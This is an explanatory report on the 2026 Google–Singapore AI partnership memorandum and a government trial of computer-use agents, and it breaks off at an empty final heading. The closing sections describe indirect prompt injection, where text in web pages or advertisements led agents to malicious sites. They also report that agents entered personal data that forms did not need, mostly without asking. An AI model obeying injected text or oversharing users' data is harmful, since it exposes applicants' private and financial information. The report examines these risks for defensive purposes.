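# The National AI Partnership between Google and Singapore

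## The agreement, the parties and the work that came before

The National AI Partnership is a memorandum of understanding (MOU) between Google and the Government of Singapore to use Google's AI systems in Singapore's public services, research, schools and companies. Google and the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), which leads the partnership for the government, announced it on 20 May 2026. The joint release, MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026), lists four aims: using AI for the public good, starting with health and life sciences; preparing the workforce; helping enterprises innovate; and creating a secure ecosystem, mostly through safety tests and guidance for AI systems. At the time of the announcement, some of the projects under these aims were already years old, while others were still under discussion.

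Google and Singapore announced the partnership at ATxSummit, the main event of the technology conference Asia Tech x Singapore. Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of MDDI, presented an update of the country's National AI Strategy in her opening keynote. IMDA's *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026) also lists an MOU between MDDI and Google's competitor OpenAI, which committed more than S$300 million, and a new research lab from NVIDIA, a chipmaker that supplies Google. The joint release on Google's partnership does not give a sum.

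### What the terms mean

An MOU is a signed statement of intended cooperation that neither side can usually enforce in court. Britain has signed similar documents with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In March 2026, a member of parliament asked whether these contained specific, measurable deliverables. The technology minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government had signed them to support industry cooperation, and pointed to the published texts. Singapore's MOU covers promises that vary widely in strength, from software that teachers already have to a hospital collaboration that Google DeepMind is still "exploring".

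"Frontier AI", a phrase that both sides use often, means the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Google's main frontier models are the Gemini family. Its Gemma models are smaller, and anyone can download their weights. The strongest frontier models come from American companies, so Singapore depends on access that another government can restrict. In July 2026, within weeks of the announcement, a Singaporean member of parliament asked how the country would secure access after a US order barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. MDDI (2026) answered that frontier access is helpful for specific uses such as advanced research. An MOU with Google gives Singapore a closer relationship with one supplier but no protection against an order from the US government.

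An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with software tools. A chatbot might explain how to apply for a grant, while an agent would open the form and start filling it in. Teo (2025), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event*, described three levels of sophistication. Simple assistants follow an instruction to analyse data, draft an email or look something up on a website. More advanced agents work through a chain of tasks, choosing each step based on the last result. The most advanced agents, which Teo presented as a future prospect, would take a high-level instruction, break it into smaller tasks by themselves, try different approaches and learn from the attempts. Singapore's agencies have worked with Google to test computer-use agents, which read a screen and click, type and scroll as a person would.

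### The parties and their projects

MDDI oversees the government's digitalisation along with the computing, cybersecurity and media sectors. Three of its agencies take part in the partnership. The Government Technology Agency (GovTech) builds digital services and platforms for the rest of the government. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) develops and regulates the media and digital industries. The Cyber Security Agency (CSA), set up in 2015, protects national networks and critical infrastructure. CSA is formally part of the Prime Minister's Office, but MDDI manages it.

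Four other public bodies have their own projects. The National Research Foundation (NRF) plans and funds public research, and the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR) carries out much of that research in its institutes. The Ministry of Education runs the school system. SG Enable is the country's focal agency for disability and inclusion.

On the company's side, Google Cloud sells computing and AI services to organisations, and Google DeepMind is the AI research laboratory that develops Gemini. The table shows who works with whom. It includes one outside body, MLCommons, a consortium that publishes benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests for scoring and comparing AI models.

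| Project | Singapore's side | Google's side |
|---|---|---|
| AI co-clinician: research on AI that supports patients and doctors under a doctor's authority | Public health clusters, none named | Google DeepMind |
| Training scientists to use Co-Scientist, a system of agents that proposes hypotheses, and similar tools | NRF | Google DeepMind |
| Secure AI tools for laboratory staff | A*STAR | Google Cloud |
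| Running assistant for blind and low-vision athletes | SG Enable | Google DeepMind |
| AI functions in teachers' software, and training for teachers | Ministry of Education | Google |
| Skills Ignition SG, a training scheme for jobseekers | IMDA | Google |
| Forward Deployed Engineers, who build systems inside customers' organisations | Singapore-based companies | Google Cloud |
| AI Agents Sandbox, a trial of computer-use agents | CSA, GovTech and IMDA | Google |
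| Safety benchmarks across languages and media | IMDA, with MLCommons | Google DeepMind |

The release also presents the partnership as building on Google Cloud's existing work with several other institutions, including the national research programme AI Singapore, the National University of Singapore and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which serves the police and other security services. The release describes no new project with these institutions, so it is unclear what the MOU changes for them.

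Google's announcement, *Accelerating AI impact in Singapore*, follows the joint release almost word for word in places, so the two amount to one account of the deal. Google DeepMind's *Strengthening Singapore's AI Future* (2026) describes the deal as part of a wider programme called National Partnerships for AI and adds two items missing from the joint release. One is research on infectious disease, part of a $7 million contribution from Google's charitable arm, Google.org, to a health coalition of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance. The other is a support programme for environmental startups, research teams and nonprofits across the Asia-Pacific region. Google DeepMind also estimated that AI could add S$3.3 billion in economic value by 2040 through faster research and development. This estimate comes from a company that sells AI, and it covers AI in general without isolating any contribution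 from the partnership.

### From the 2022 memorandum to the 2026 investment

The partnership's direct predecessor was an MOU on AI that Google Cloud and the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group (SNDGG) announced on 23 August 2022. SNDGG, which sat under the Prime Minister's Office and included GovTech, coordinated government digitalisation at the time. According to MDDI's *SNDGG Partners with Google Cloud to Enhance AI Innovation in Singapore* (2022), the MOU covered three areas. Google Cloud and other Alphabet companies would develop and test AI applications with agencies, in sectors such as finance, sustainability and healthcare. Google Cloud would also train and certify selected public officers, and support the government's work on AI governance and ethics.

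Chng Zhenzhi, who directed the government's National AI Office, was frank about the exchange. Singapore would gain Google's expertise and investment, and Google could try out new products in Singapore before introducing them to the region and beyond. The same bargain is visible in 2026, when Ben King, Google's managing director in Singapore, called the new partnership a "scalable blueprint" for the world. (The 2026 release describes the earlier MOU as the first public-private AI partnership of its kind in Singapore. The 2022 wording was narrower: it was the National AI Office's first with a global technology company.)

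A cloud agreement followed on 31 May 2023. MDDI's *Launch of the Artificial Intelligence Government Cloud Cluster* (2023) describes a dedicated computing environment in Singapore where agencies could build applications on Google Cloud's hardware and models, with GovTech as the first public-sector user. Google Cloud and GovTech also planned to expand training, with courses for 150,000 public officers across 16 ministries and more than 50 statutory boards.

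A separate agreement covered cybersecurity. In October 2023, CSA (2023) announced an MOU with Google, and another with Microsoft, on sharing threat intelligence, running joint operations against cybercrime, and exchanging knowledge about new technologies such as AI.

By August 2025 attention had moved to agents. At a Google Cloud conference on 28 August, Teo announced that GovTech would work with Google on a sandbox, a controlled setting in which agencies could try agents on public-sector tasks. Google would give MDDI's agencies early access to Project Mariner, its computer-use tool. Teo wanted the trial to help settle what permissions an agent should have, when a human should step in, and who answers for a mistake. CSA's *AI Agents* confirms that CSA, GovTech, IMDA and Google launched the sandbox that month.

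At the same time, Google Cloud offered guarantees about where customers' data would stay and a version of its cloud that runs Gemini on a customer's own premises, according to *Google Cloud expands Gemini AI, strengthens Singapore focus* from the Economic Development Board (EDB), Singapore's investment-promotion agency. GovInsider's *Singapore government first in Asia to deploy agentic AI* describes public officers using Google's agents on an air-gapped cloud, which has no connection to the public internet. Agents need access to files and accounts to do much, so such arrangements determine which government work they can be used for.

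The CSA agreement came up for renewal in October 2025. At Singapore International Cyber Week, Teo (2025) said in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at HLP (AI)* that CSA would sign memoranda of cooperation with Google, Amazon Web Services and TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Google's memorandum covers AI-driven intelligence sharing, joint operations, technical work on security tools, and training, according to *Google & CSA join forces to boost Singapore cyber resilience* (Williams, 2025). The main change from the 2023 text is that AI is now the means of doing the work, where before it was a topic for discussion.

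Google opened a DeepMind research lab in Singapore in November 2025 and announced a larger expansion on 10 February 2026. EDB's *Google expands R&D footprint in Singapore, scaling teams and upskilling programmes* lists the growing teams as software engineering, user-experience design and research science, with an emphasis on cloud engineering. In its own release, Google reported nearly 3,000 employees in Singapore and US$5 billion of investment in technical infrastructure. The US$5 billion is the total Google had invested by then, not the size of the new commitment.

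That February release grouped Google's new initiatives under societal challenges, enterprise innovation, an AI-ready workforce and a secure ecosystem. These are also the four aims of the National AI Partnership. The May MOU in large part gave a government framework to a programme that Google had already laid out.

Teo also spoke at the February event and welcomed a planned Google Cloud engineering centre. Her reason, given in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google for Singapore 2026* (Teo, 2026), was that talk about the potential of agents is theoretical until someone puts them into production, and that a government that deals with the public cannot risk visible failures.

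### The National AI Strategy and the turn to deployment

Singapore has had a National AI Strategy since 2019. Lawrence Wong, now prime minister, launched the second version in December 2023. It is built around ten "enablers" such as research, talent, data and computing power. In February 2026 the government added a National AI Council, chaired by Wong. Singapore Budget's *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage* (2026) gives the council the job of steering the strategy and commissioning "AI Missions", attempts to change whole sectors of the economy.

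The 20 May 2026 update keeps the ten enablers and sets a new priority for each. Teo (2026), in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*, called it a "double-click" rather than a reboot. MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) sorts the priorities into three groups: deeper change in selected sectors and the public service, wider everyday use of AI by firms and workers, and a stronger position for Singapore as a place to develop and test AI. The Missions cover advanced manufacturing, financial services, connectivity (air, sea and land transport) and healthcare, which make up around 40% of GDP. The government also aims to help 10,000 enterprises move AI from experiments into daily operations over three years, and to help 100,000 workers become competent with AI in their own fields.

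The Singapore Government emphasises deployment because, according to its full strategy document, most businesses that use AI are still experimenting and few have seen returns across the whole enterprise, even though models have become more capable and much cheaper to run. The document warns of "K-shaped" outcomes, in which a small group of firms, workers and countries pulls ahead and the rest fall behind. Its evidence for the gap between use and returns is a 2025 report by the consultancy McKinsey, so this part of the diagnosis concerns companies in general more than Singaporean ones.

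Other reasons are particular to Singapore. The country is short of workers, as Teo noted in October 2025, and agents might take over some routine work. Its home market is also small, and Teo conceded at ATxSummit that this market alone "may not warrant so much attention" from leading technology companies. The government therefore offers them difficult problems, access to data and room to experiment, hoping that what works at Changi Airport or in a Singaporean hospital will sell elsewhere. The government says deployment also helps it regulate. It prefers to test its assumptions through voluntary frameworks and trials before it legislates, though it is also assessing whether Singapore needs a general AI law.

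Google's partnership fits some parts of this strategy better than others. The co-clinician research is relevant to the healthcare Mission, and A*STAR's work on materials could be useful in manufacturing, but the joint release lists no project in finance or transport. The government also has access to frontier models through other companies. OpenAI helped build a chatbot that guides citizens to public services, and Microsoft's researchers work with the healthcare group SingHealth. Google's strongest research ties are in language. Google DeepMind works with AI Singapore on SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, and on a shared library of datasets in those languages.

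The public research budget is separate from these company agreements and includes no money from Google. MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026), dated 24 January, four months before the MOU, commits more than S$1 billion between 2025 and 2030. The money will go to fundamental research, including new centres of excellence on topics such as responsible and resource-efficient AI; to applied research for industry; and to training, from pre-university students up to faculty. JTC's *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years* describes it as a second tranche, after more than S$500 million between 2019 and 2023. The NRF supports the research plan and is also the agency working with Google DeepMind to train scientists on the company's tools.

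## What the published documents commit each side to

Google and MDDI do not appear to have published the memorandum itself. Readers have to infer each side's commitments from the joint release, Google's own post and a text from Google DeepMind, all dated 20 May 2026.

### The status of each project

The table sorts the projects by the verbs in the joint release from MDDI and Google. "In place" covers anything people could already use or read on 20 May. "Under way" covers work the two sides described as happening, and "planned" covers work they described as still to come. "Exploring" means they had not yet said they would do it.

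| Project | Key wording | Status on 20 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI functions in teachers' software | Google "has enabled" them | In place |
| AI Agents Sandbox | A white paper "discusses findings" | In place |
| Skills Ignition SG and related courses | Google will "continue to build on" them | In place |
| Wider AI work with the Ministry of Education, including teacher training | The two sides "are expanding" it | Under way |
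| Running assistant for blind and low-vision athletes | Google DeepMind "is developing" it | Under way |
| Safety benchmarks across languages and media | Google DeepMind "is collaborating" on them | Under way |
| Training scientists to use Co-Scientist and similar tools | Google DeepMind "is partnering" to train them and "will also host workshops" | Under way, workshops planned |
| AI tools for A*STAR's staff | A*STAR "plans to equip" them | Planned |
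| Forward Deployed Engineers | The expanded team "will help" companies | Planned |
| AI co-clinician | Google DeepMind "is exploring a collaboration" | Exploring |

The two extra projects in Google DeepMind's text, on infectious disease and environmental startups, would both count as planned.

Everything in place on 20 May predated the agreement, so none of it resulted from the MOU. The release names health as the starting point for the research effort, but the main healthcare project, the co-clinician, has the weakest wording of any item in the table. The wording includes no named hospital, no start date and no description of what patients or doctors in Singapore would try.

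The verbs in a press release are only a rough guide to a project's status. "Is partnering" could describe either a signed contract with a timetable or a couple of meetings. The status of the training for scientists is the hardest to determine, because the release doesn't make clear whether any researcher had yet attended a session.

The release also contains no sum of money, deadline or numerical target. Its only figures are in a footnote and describe past results. Skills Ignition SG had trained 28,000 people, and a newer scheme for workers in non-technical jobs had taken on 600 trainees and 27 organisations. Google offers its Gemini Academy courses to "every Singaporean", without stating how many people it expects to attend or by when. Chng Kai Fong, the permanent secretary of MDDI, said the partnership allows the government to deploy frontier AI "at scale", but the release includes no measure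 for checking this.

### Where the texts differ

The joint release and Google's post describe the A*STAR project differently. In the joint release, A*STAR "plans to equip" its researchers and staff with secure AI tools on Google Cloud. This states a customer's intention, and A*STAR could still buy less than it planned or nothing at all. Google's post has "we'll equip researchers and staff", which is a supplier's promise and doesn't mention the agency's decision.

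The copy of *Singapore and Google partner to accelerate AI for good* on EDB's website carries a note that Google and MDDI issued the release jointly. "Plans to equip" is therefore Google's wording as well as the ministry's, and Google described the same project as a plan and as a promise on the same day. The joint wording is safer to rely on because both parties stand behind it. A*STAR could have bought nothing a year later without breaking any commitment in the "plans to equip" sentence. The joint release also contains a firmer statement, that Google and A*STAR "will collaborate" to turn laboratory discoveries into valuable products, but it is too general to test. Neither text gives the number of staff, the date or who pays.

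Google's post also states a more ambitious goal on safety. In the joint release, the partnership "supports" Singapore's ambition to become a global hub for trust technologies, meaning tools and frameworks for using AI safely. In Google's post, the partnership "aims to establish" the country as a "global lighthouse" for them. Both documents list the same projects under this goal.

### What remains unpublished

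Without the text of the memorandum, nobody outside the two parties can check how long it runs, how either side can end it, whether any of its clauses are binding or what its data terms are. The closest the joint release comes to data terms is a line about A*STAR's researchers working in a "governed environment" that safeguards intellectual property. That line doesn't establish who would own a hypothesis that Google's tools helped generate.

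No answer in Singapore's parliament appears to deal with the memorandum either, though one from six weeks before the announcement addresses some of the same issues. Andre Low, an MP, asked whether the government lets foreign companies' AI platforms process citizens' data, and what would stop a foreign government from forcing a company to hand it over. MDDI (2026) replied that Singapore uses international vendors and limits their access to what a task requires. It expects vendors to encrypt data and not to retain it, and it may require them to keep sensitive data within the country. Contracts set out how a vendor can access, use and store the data.

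The ministry says these measures "help to prevent" disclosure, including to foreign governments, but doesn't guarantee it. Its answer suggests that the enforceable rules are in the contracts agencies sign with each vendor. If agencies settle data protection there, the memorandum may have little need to cover it, and the omission would be less worrying. But the contracts aren't public either, and the answer covers vendors in general rather than Google's projects in particular.

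### Singapore's agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic

Singapore signed memoranda with three other AI companies in 2026, and they help show which features of the Google deal are unusual. MDDI and OpenAI announced the first at the same summit as the Google deal (MDDI, *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*). IMDA and Microsoft signed the second on 12 June (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). Koh (2026), in *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety*, reported the third, between MDDI and Anthropic, on 14 October.

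| Company | Money announced | Dates and targets | Access to models for safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (May) | None | None | Joint work on agents and benchmarks; no mention of unreleased models |
| OpenAI (May) | More than S$300 million | More than 200 roles "in the next few years" | No mention |
| Microsoft (June) | None | A joint white paper, with no date | The two sides will explore a framework for access |
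| Anthropic (October) | None | None | Technical exchanges, without priority access to unreleased models |

Google is thus typical in giving no figure, and OpenAI is the exception. EDB's *OpenAI, NVIDIA and KPMG among major firms* notes that OpenAI gave no timeframe for spending the S$300 million, and the ministry's release doesn't divide the sum between salaries, computing and grants. Still, a journalist can check in a few years whether the lab employs 200 people. Google is also expanding its team of Forward Deployed Engineers, who would do much the same work as OpenAI's, but it gave no headcount.

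The Microsoft memorandum is the most direct about testing. It followed the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic released the model only to selected firms. IMDA told Lee that earlier access would let trusted partners strengthen their defences.

Microsoft was an odd choice of partner for this, since it isn't a leading developer of frontier models. IMDA explained the choice by saying that the company has its own models and also sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's through its cloud. According to TechNode Global, the planned white paper will examine what government agencies and infrastructure operators need from frontier models, and what model providers have to consider before granting access. That could be useful groundwork for arranging access, but Microsoft did not promise to provide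 any.

Anthropic's agreement deals more directly with the models themselves. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*, lists technical exchanges with Singapore's safety institutions on evaluating models, testing standards and responding to incidents, along with data from the company's research on how people use AI. But Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of Asia-Pacific policy, said at the signing that Singapore does not receive priority access to unreleased models. Google and MDDI's announcements leave open whether Singapore gets such access to Gemini.

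GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led a US$30 billion funding round in Anthropic in February 2026, as Koh notes. Singapore will therefore help to evaluate the models of a company in which it has a good deal of money. This is a further complication that the Google deal doesn't share, at least on the public record.

None of the four announcements claims exclusivity, and the government doesn't act as if it had granted any. OpenAI and Google are both training teachers. More than 1,500 officers at GovTech, which tests agents with Google, write software with Anthropic's Claude Code. In its July answer on access to frontier models, MDDI told parliament that it would "diversify" through partnerships with multiple providers, partly to keep its freedom to choose among them. It added that most industry, government and research uses don't need a frontier model. An unpublished clause could give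 Google some preference, but Singapore's conduct since May gives little reason to suspect one.

### Google DeepMind's partnerships in other countries

The Singapore deal is part of a series. Google DeepMind's *National Partnerships for AI* also lists work with the governments of Britain, the United States, India and South Korea, under headings such as public services, science, education and security. The British deal is the closest comparison because the British government published its whole text.

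The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), runs for 36 months. It is voluntary and not legally binding, creates no financial commitments and does not oblige either side to pursue a commercial agreement. Under its terms, taking part will neither help nor harm Google in future government tenders. Both sides must handle shared data under British privacy law, and they need a separate agreement before they process personal data.

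Much of the British text is as tentative as Singapore's announcements. Google DeepMind "may offer" engineering expertise, "will explore" a version of Gemini for government departments and "will seek to develop" one based on England's school curriculum. The two firmer promises are that British scientists will get priority access to the company's latest scientific models and that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, will get priority technical access to its frontier models. AISI had already been testing the company's models for some time. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research memorandum in which the institute and the company agreed to share data and publish together, beginning with research on ways to monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer and on AI's effects on the economy.

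Singapore's announcements contain no equivalent to either form of priority access that Google promised Britain. Singapore's scientists get training and workshops, and its evaluators get joint research on benchmarks. Singapore may have negotiated more in private, but in the published documents Google promised Britain more.

The British case also shows why it matters that Singapore has published only press releases. On the day of the signing, the UK government's *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth* announced that Google DeepMind would open its first automated laboratory in Britain the following year, with a focus on superconductors. The memorandum mentions neither the date nor superconductors, and commits the two sides to "work together to support the launch" of automated laboratories. The press release also says that the government and the company still had to determine how priority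 access for scientists would work. British readers can compare the two documents to see which promises are in the agreement and which are only in the publicity. Nobody outside the Singapore deal can do this, and some of the projects in the joint release may not appear in Singapore's memorandum.

Google DeepMind announced a partnership with South Korea a month before Singapore's. The firmest commitment in *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026) is an "AI Campus" inside Google's Seoul offices, where Korean researchers can work with the company's staff. The company will begin by exploring collaborations with two universities and three biology research hubs, and it is also exploring internships. It will work with Korea's AI safety institute on "research and best practices", which is about as specific as the benchmark project in Singapore. The partnership has no stated budget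 or deadline.

The India announcement contains more figures than Singapore's. *Accelerating discovery in India through AI-powered science and education* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and Kohli, 2026) describes a project to add a Gemini assistant to two million textbooks, across more than 250 titles and 2,000 schools. This target can be checked, although the partner is a private publisher. The post also announces a $30 million fund for scientific uses of AI, but researchers anywhere in the world can apply, so the money isn't reserved for India. The post does not mention access for safety testers.

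The American entry on Google DeepMind's overview page does state an amount, $40 million in AI tools for science, provided with the Department of Energy. Although this seems to be the value of the tools rather than cash, it shows that Google can put a figure on a national partnership.

### Whether a loose agreement is a good one

One argument for a loose memorandum is that in May 2026 nobody knew much about which of these projects would work. If a hospital group had signed a binding contract for the co-clinician before testing it with its own patients, and the system had then disappointed its doctors, the group would have had to pay for something it didn't want or try to get out of the contract. Under an agreement to explore, it can look at the evidence, run a small trial and leave. Models also change within months, and a detailed contract written around the Gemini of May 2026 might oblige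 an agency to accept an outdated product. The Ministry of Education seems to have kept this flexibility, since it presents its work with Google as part of a broader effort to evaluate how such software can help schools.

IMDA made a related argument about the Microsoft memorandum, saying that AI is moving faster than any single actor can manage. On this view, signing is meant to get engineers and officials working together early, and negotiating penalties would delay that.

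Google is also free to withdraw. It could abandon the running assistant or move its engineers to another country, and Singapore would probably have no claim under the memorandum. As a small country with a small market, Singapore has more to lose from this mutual freedom than Google does.

The case against is about accountability. Without a deadline, Google DeepMind could still be "exploring" the co-clinician in 2030 without having broken its word. Without a target, either side can call almost any result a success. When asked about deliverables, Britain's technology minister could point to the published texts, while a Singaporean minister would have only the press releases. Agencies that try out Google's tools will also learn to work with them, which could give the company an advantage when they come to buy. Britain's memorandum addresses this with its clause on tenders. Singapore's ordinary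 procurement rules presumably still apply, but the joint release does not mention them.

Turning Singapore's memorandum into a binding contract might change less than critics of the memorandum would hope. The European Union offers a partial test, because it has legal powers where Singapore relies on goodwill. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from the developers of frontier models and request access to the models themselves. Yet Constantin reports that the office has struggled to get that access, including to Anthropic's Mythos. She also cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought control over what outside reviewers may publish. A legal right to test a model is less useful if the regulator can't make a company cooperate in practice.

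The critics have the better argument about publishing the text, however, because agencies don't need secrecy to keep the flexibility they value. Britain's memorandum leaves both sides free to walk away, and the public can still read it and see when it expires. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is also voluntary and public. The Australian Government (2026) published its memorandum with Anthropic too. Singapore may have security or commercial reasons for keeping parts of its own text private, but these governments presumably had similar concerns and still found something they could release.

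Publication would help only to a limited extent, since the British text also contains few deliverables. A short public list of projects would do more for accountability. Agencies could state what each project should achieve and when they will decide whether to continue it, and announce when they drop one. Keeping the list would not bind them to any project on it.

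## The four-month trial of AI agents on government tasks

The AI Agents Sandbox ended before Google and MDDI announced the National AI Partnership in May 2026. For about four months from August 2025, Google and three Singaporean agencies (CSA, GovTech and IMDA) tried using AI agents to check government websites, test chatbots for safety and help people apply for social assistance. The agents completed much of this work but were not as good at leaving out personal data that a form didn't need. They also occasionally went to the wrong site because of text on a web page.

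### How a computer-use agent works

Programs usually control one another through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands that one program accepts from another. A computer-use agent can manage without one, because it works from the same screen a person would see. It goes through a loop:

1. The software around the model takes a screenshot of the browser.
2. The model receives the screenshot, along with the user's goal and usually a record of the steps so far.
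3. The model interprets the picture and chooses an action, such as clicking a button, typing in a box or scrolling down.
4. The software carries out the action and takes a new screenshot, which starts the next round.

The loop ends when the model judges that it has finished, when it hands over to a person or when it reaches a limit on the number of steps.

*Building Computer Use Agents*, a post on Google's developer forum, contrasts this loop with older office automation. The older tools find a button by its place in the page's code, so a small redesign can break them. A model that looks at the page can usually still find a "Submit" button after someone has moved it or changed its colour. But the agent has to read each screen correctly, and an early mistake can carry through to later steps. If it misreads a monthly income as a weekly one on the second screen, its later answers may be consistent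 with that figure but still wrong.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organisations that want to use agents, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is what the agent's tools and permissions let it do. Autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. An agency that gives an agent a few predefined commands knows in advance roughly what the agent could do. An agent with a browser can do almost anything a person with a browser can, so its action-space is very large even if its instructions are strict.

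### How the agencies set up the trial

When Teo announced the sandbox in August 2025, the minister suggested that agents might improve public services by guiding businesses through licences that involve several agencies and by helping social workers with their clients' paperwork. Only the social services idea became part of the trial. The participants added website and chatbot testing because, according to CSA, they wanted uses with different levels of risk. An agent that misses a broken link wastes an engineer's time, while one that enters the wrong income on an application could cost a family money.

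GovInsider reported that the agencies would get early access to Project Mariner through the Gemini API, but CSA's summary of the findings does not name the model they tested. This omission matters because Google has since built computer use into general models such as Gemini 3 Flash, and an agency that bought an agent today would get something different from what was tested.

The summary also gives no numbers apart from the length of the trial, omitting the number of websites, prompts and applications, and any error rate. The fullest press account of the white paper, from Fintech News Singapore, gives more detail about what went wrong but describes frequency only in phrases such as "a significant number of cases". These accounts are therefore good evidence of the kinds of mistakes agents made, but not of how often they made them.

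### Testing websites and chatbots

In the website trial, the agents measured how quickly pages responded and checked whether search functions returned results within a set time. They also looked for faults that the testers had planted, including inactive pages, placeholder text, and mismatched addresses from a staging site (a separate copy where engineers try out changes). CSA reports that the agents correctly identified these faults.

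Planting faults is a sensible method because the testers know the right answers. But to judge the agent, an agency would also need to know how many faults it missed and how often it flagged a healthy page. An ordinary link checker can find dead pages quickly and cheaply. Agents would be more useful for finding pages that load normally but show the wrong content, since that takes some understanding of what the page says. Neither CSA nor Fintech News Singapore reports a comparison with conventional tools, so it's unclear how much better the agents were, if at all.

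This is still the easiest of the three uses to recommend. An engineer can check the agent's findings before changing anything, and the agent can do the work without seeing anyone's personal data.

The chatbot trial used AI agents to test chatbots. Before an agency releases a chatbot, testers send it many difficult or harmful prompts to see how it responds. Doing this by hand is slow, particularly when chatbots have different interfaces and the prompts are in several languages. According to Fintech News Singapore, the agents entered prompts with almost full accuracy across languages and formats.

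A safety test involves entering prompts correctly and judging whether the chatbot's answers are acceptable. The published accounts give no accuracy figure for the judging. CSA concludes that agents can "reliably" perform safety testing at scale, while acknowledging that the approach is not free of errors. The evidence in its summary supports a narrower conclusion, that agents can do most of the work of entering prompts.

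At the start of the trial, the agent's underlying model also had default content filters that blocked some of the test prompts as unhelpful or potentially harmful. Such filtering is reasonable for a product on general release, but it interfered with safety testing, which requires sending harmful prompts.

CSA recommends that agents be safe by default and that organisations be able to adjust them within limits. Those limits matter because an agent with weaker filters could do more damage outside the test. The episode also shows that a government tester depends on its supplier. If Google controls the filters, an agency may need Google's cooperation to run certain tests, including tests of Google's own products.

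### Applying for social assistance

The social assistance trial was the most ambitious because the agents had to guide users through a whole application. They asked for clarification when information was missing or inconsistent, such as when financial details were incomplete. CSA suggests that such an agent could reduce the need for helplines, in-person assistance and follow-up calls about incomplete forms.

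The table follows an invented applicant, a cleaner who has lost her job and applies for cash assistance. The form is simplified, and the trial may not have included every step.

| What the agent does | What a person has to decide | Where data can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the applicant's request and a folder of documents | Which documents the agent may see | The folder may contain papers that the application doesn't need, such as a medical letter |
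| Opens the agency's website and reaches the login page | Whether to let the agent continue; the applicant enters her own password | A screenshot could capture login details |
| Copies her identity number, household and earnings into the form | Which figure is right when two payslips disagree | Every screenshot includes whatever personal data is on the screen |
| Reaches a question about her partner's income and finds no answer | Whether to supply a figure, explain the gap or stop | The agent might use information from an unrelated document |
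| Fills in a box about her circumstances | What the agency needs to know | The agent may mention an illness or a debt that nobody asked about |
| Comes across a link or an advertisement | Whether to leave the agency's website | Another site could receive her data |
| Shows her the finished form | Whether it is accurate and ready to submit | Once she submits it, the agency holds any surplus data too |

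The trial's clearest failure would appear in the box about her circumstances. The testers gave the agent information that the application did not require, to see whether it could tell what was relevant. Fintech News Singapore reports that in a significant number of cases the agent entered some of this information, and only occasionally asked a person first. This breaks the principle of data minimisation, which is to collect and use only the personal data that a task requires.

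Someone helping a friend with a form might make the same mistake and write down too much, hoping to strengthen the case. Extra information can help an agent, since knowing about the cleaner's medical bills may let it correctly interpret a question it would otherwise get wrong. But that information also increases the harm from a leak, which the white paper describes as a trade-off between utility and privacy.

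Better instructions might lead the agent to type less data into the form, but its screenshots would still contain that data. If the cleaner's bank balance is on the screen, the agent captures it even if the task doesn't require it. What happens to the screenshot afterwards depends on where the model runs and what the supplier may keep. The agency's contract with the supplier should specify both, but such contracts are not public.

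A more reliable approach is to keep the data away from the agent. IMDA's framework describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. The company keeps salaries, identity numbers and bank details inside protected hardware and gives the agent only reference codes, so the agent can't reveal the data itself. A benefits agency could similarly fill in some fields directly from official records. But it would also have to hide those fields in the agent's screenshots, and then the agent could no longer check them for mistakes.

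Another company in the framework, Cyber Sierra, has an agent that fills in security questionnaires, a task fairly similar to filling in a benefits form. The company found that the agent gave inaccurate answers when its files contained expired versions of the same document. Its engineers organised the documents by date and subject so that the agent received only current ones. The cleaner's folder could cause the same problem if it contained payslips from her old job.

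### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts text where an agent will read it, such as on a web page, and the agent mistakes the text for an instruction. Ordinary software keeps its commands separate from the data it processes, but a language model receives both in the same input and has to tell them apart. It usually does so correctly, but an attacker needs only one version of the text to work.

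In the website and social assistance trials, the testers exposed agents to settings where malicious instructions could plausibly appear in a page's content, such as in an advertisement. According to Fintech News Singapore, such instructions could trick an agent into treating a harmful action as necessary to finish its real task. The social assistance agent also occasionally went to other, potentially malicious websites after misreading text on the page as an instruction. CSA considers this the most prominent cybersecurity risk from the trial and warns that an attack could even run code on a machine.

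"Occasionally" is hard to interpret without a number. If it happened in one application in a thousand, it would happen about a hundred times a year in a scheme with 100,000 annual applicants. The affected applicants would also have just given the agent their financial details.

Some defences don't depend on the model's judgement. For example, an agency could restrict the agent's browser to the agency's own website, so that the agent couldn't follow a stray instruction to another site. IMDA recommends fixed limits like this over written instructions, which the model may not follow. The framework also refers organisations to CSA's guidance on taint tracing, a method of mapping every route untrusted data could take through a system.

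Fixed limits have a weakness too, because they don't check whether a permitted action makes sense in context. If hostile text on an approved page tells the agent to change the bank account on a form, the agent's permissions allow the change. The applicant still has to check the account number before she submits the form.

### What the trial led the agencies to recommend

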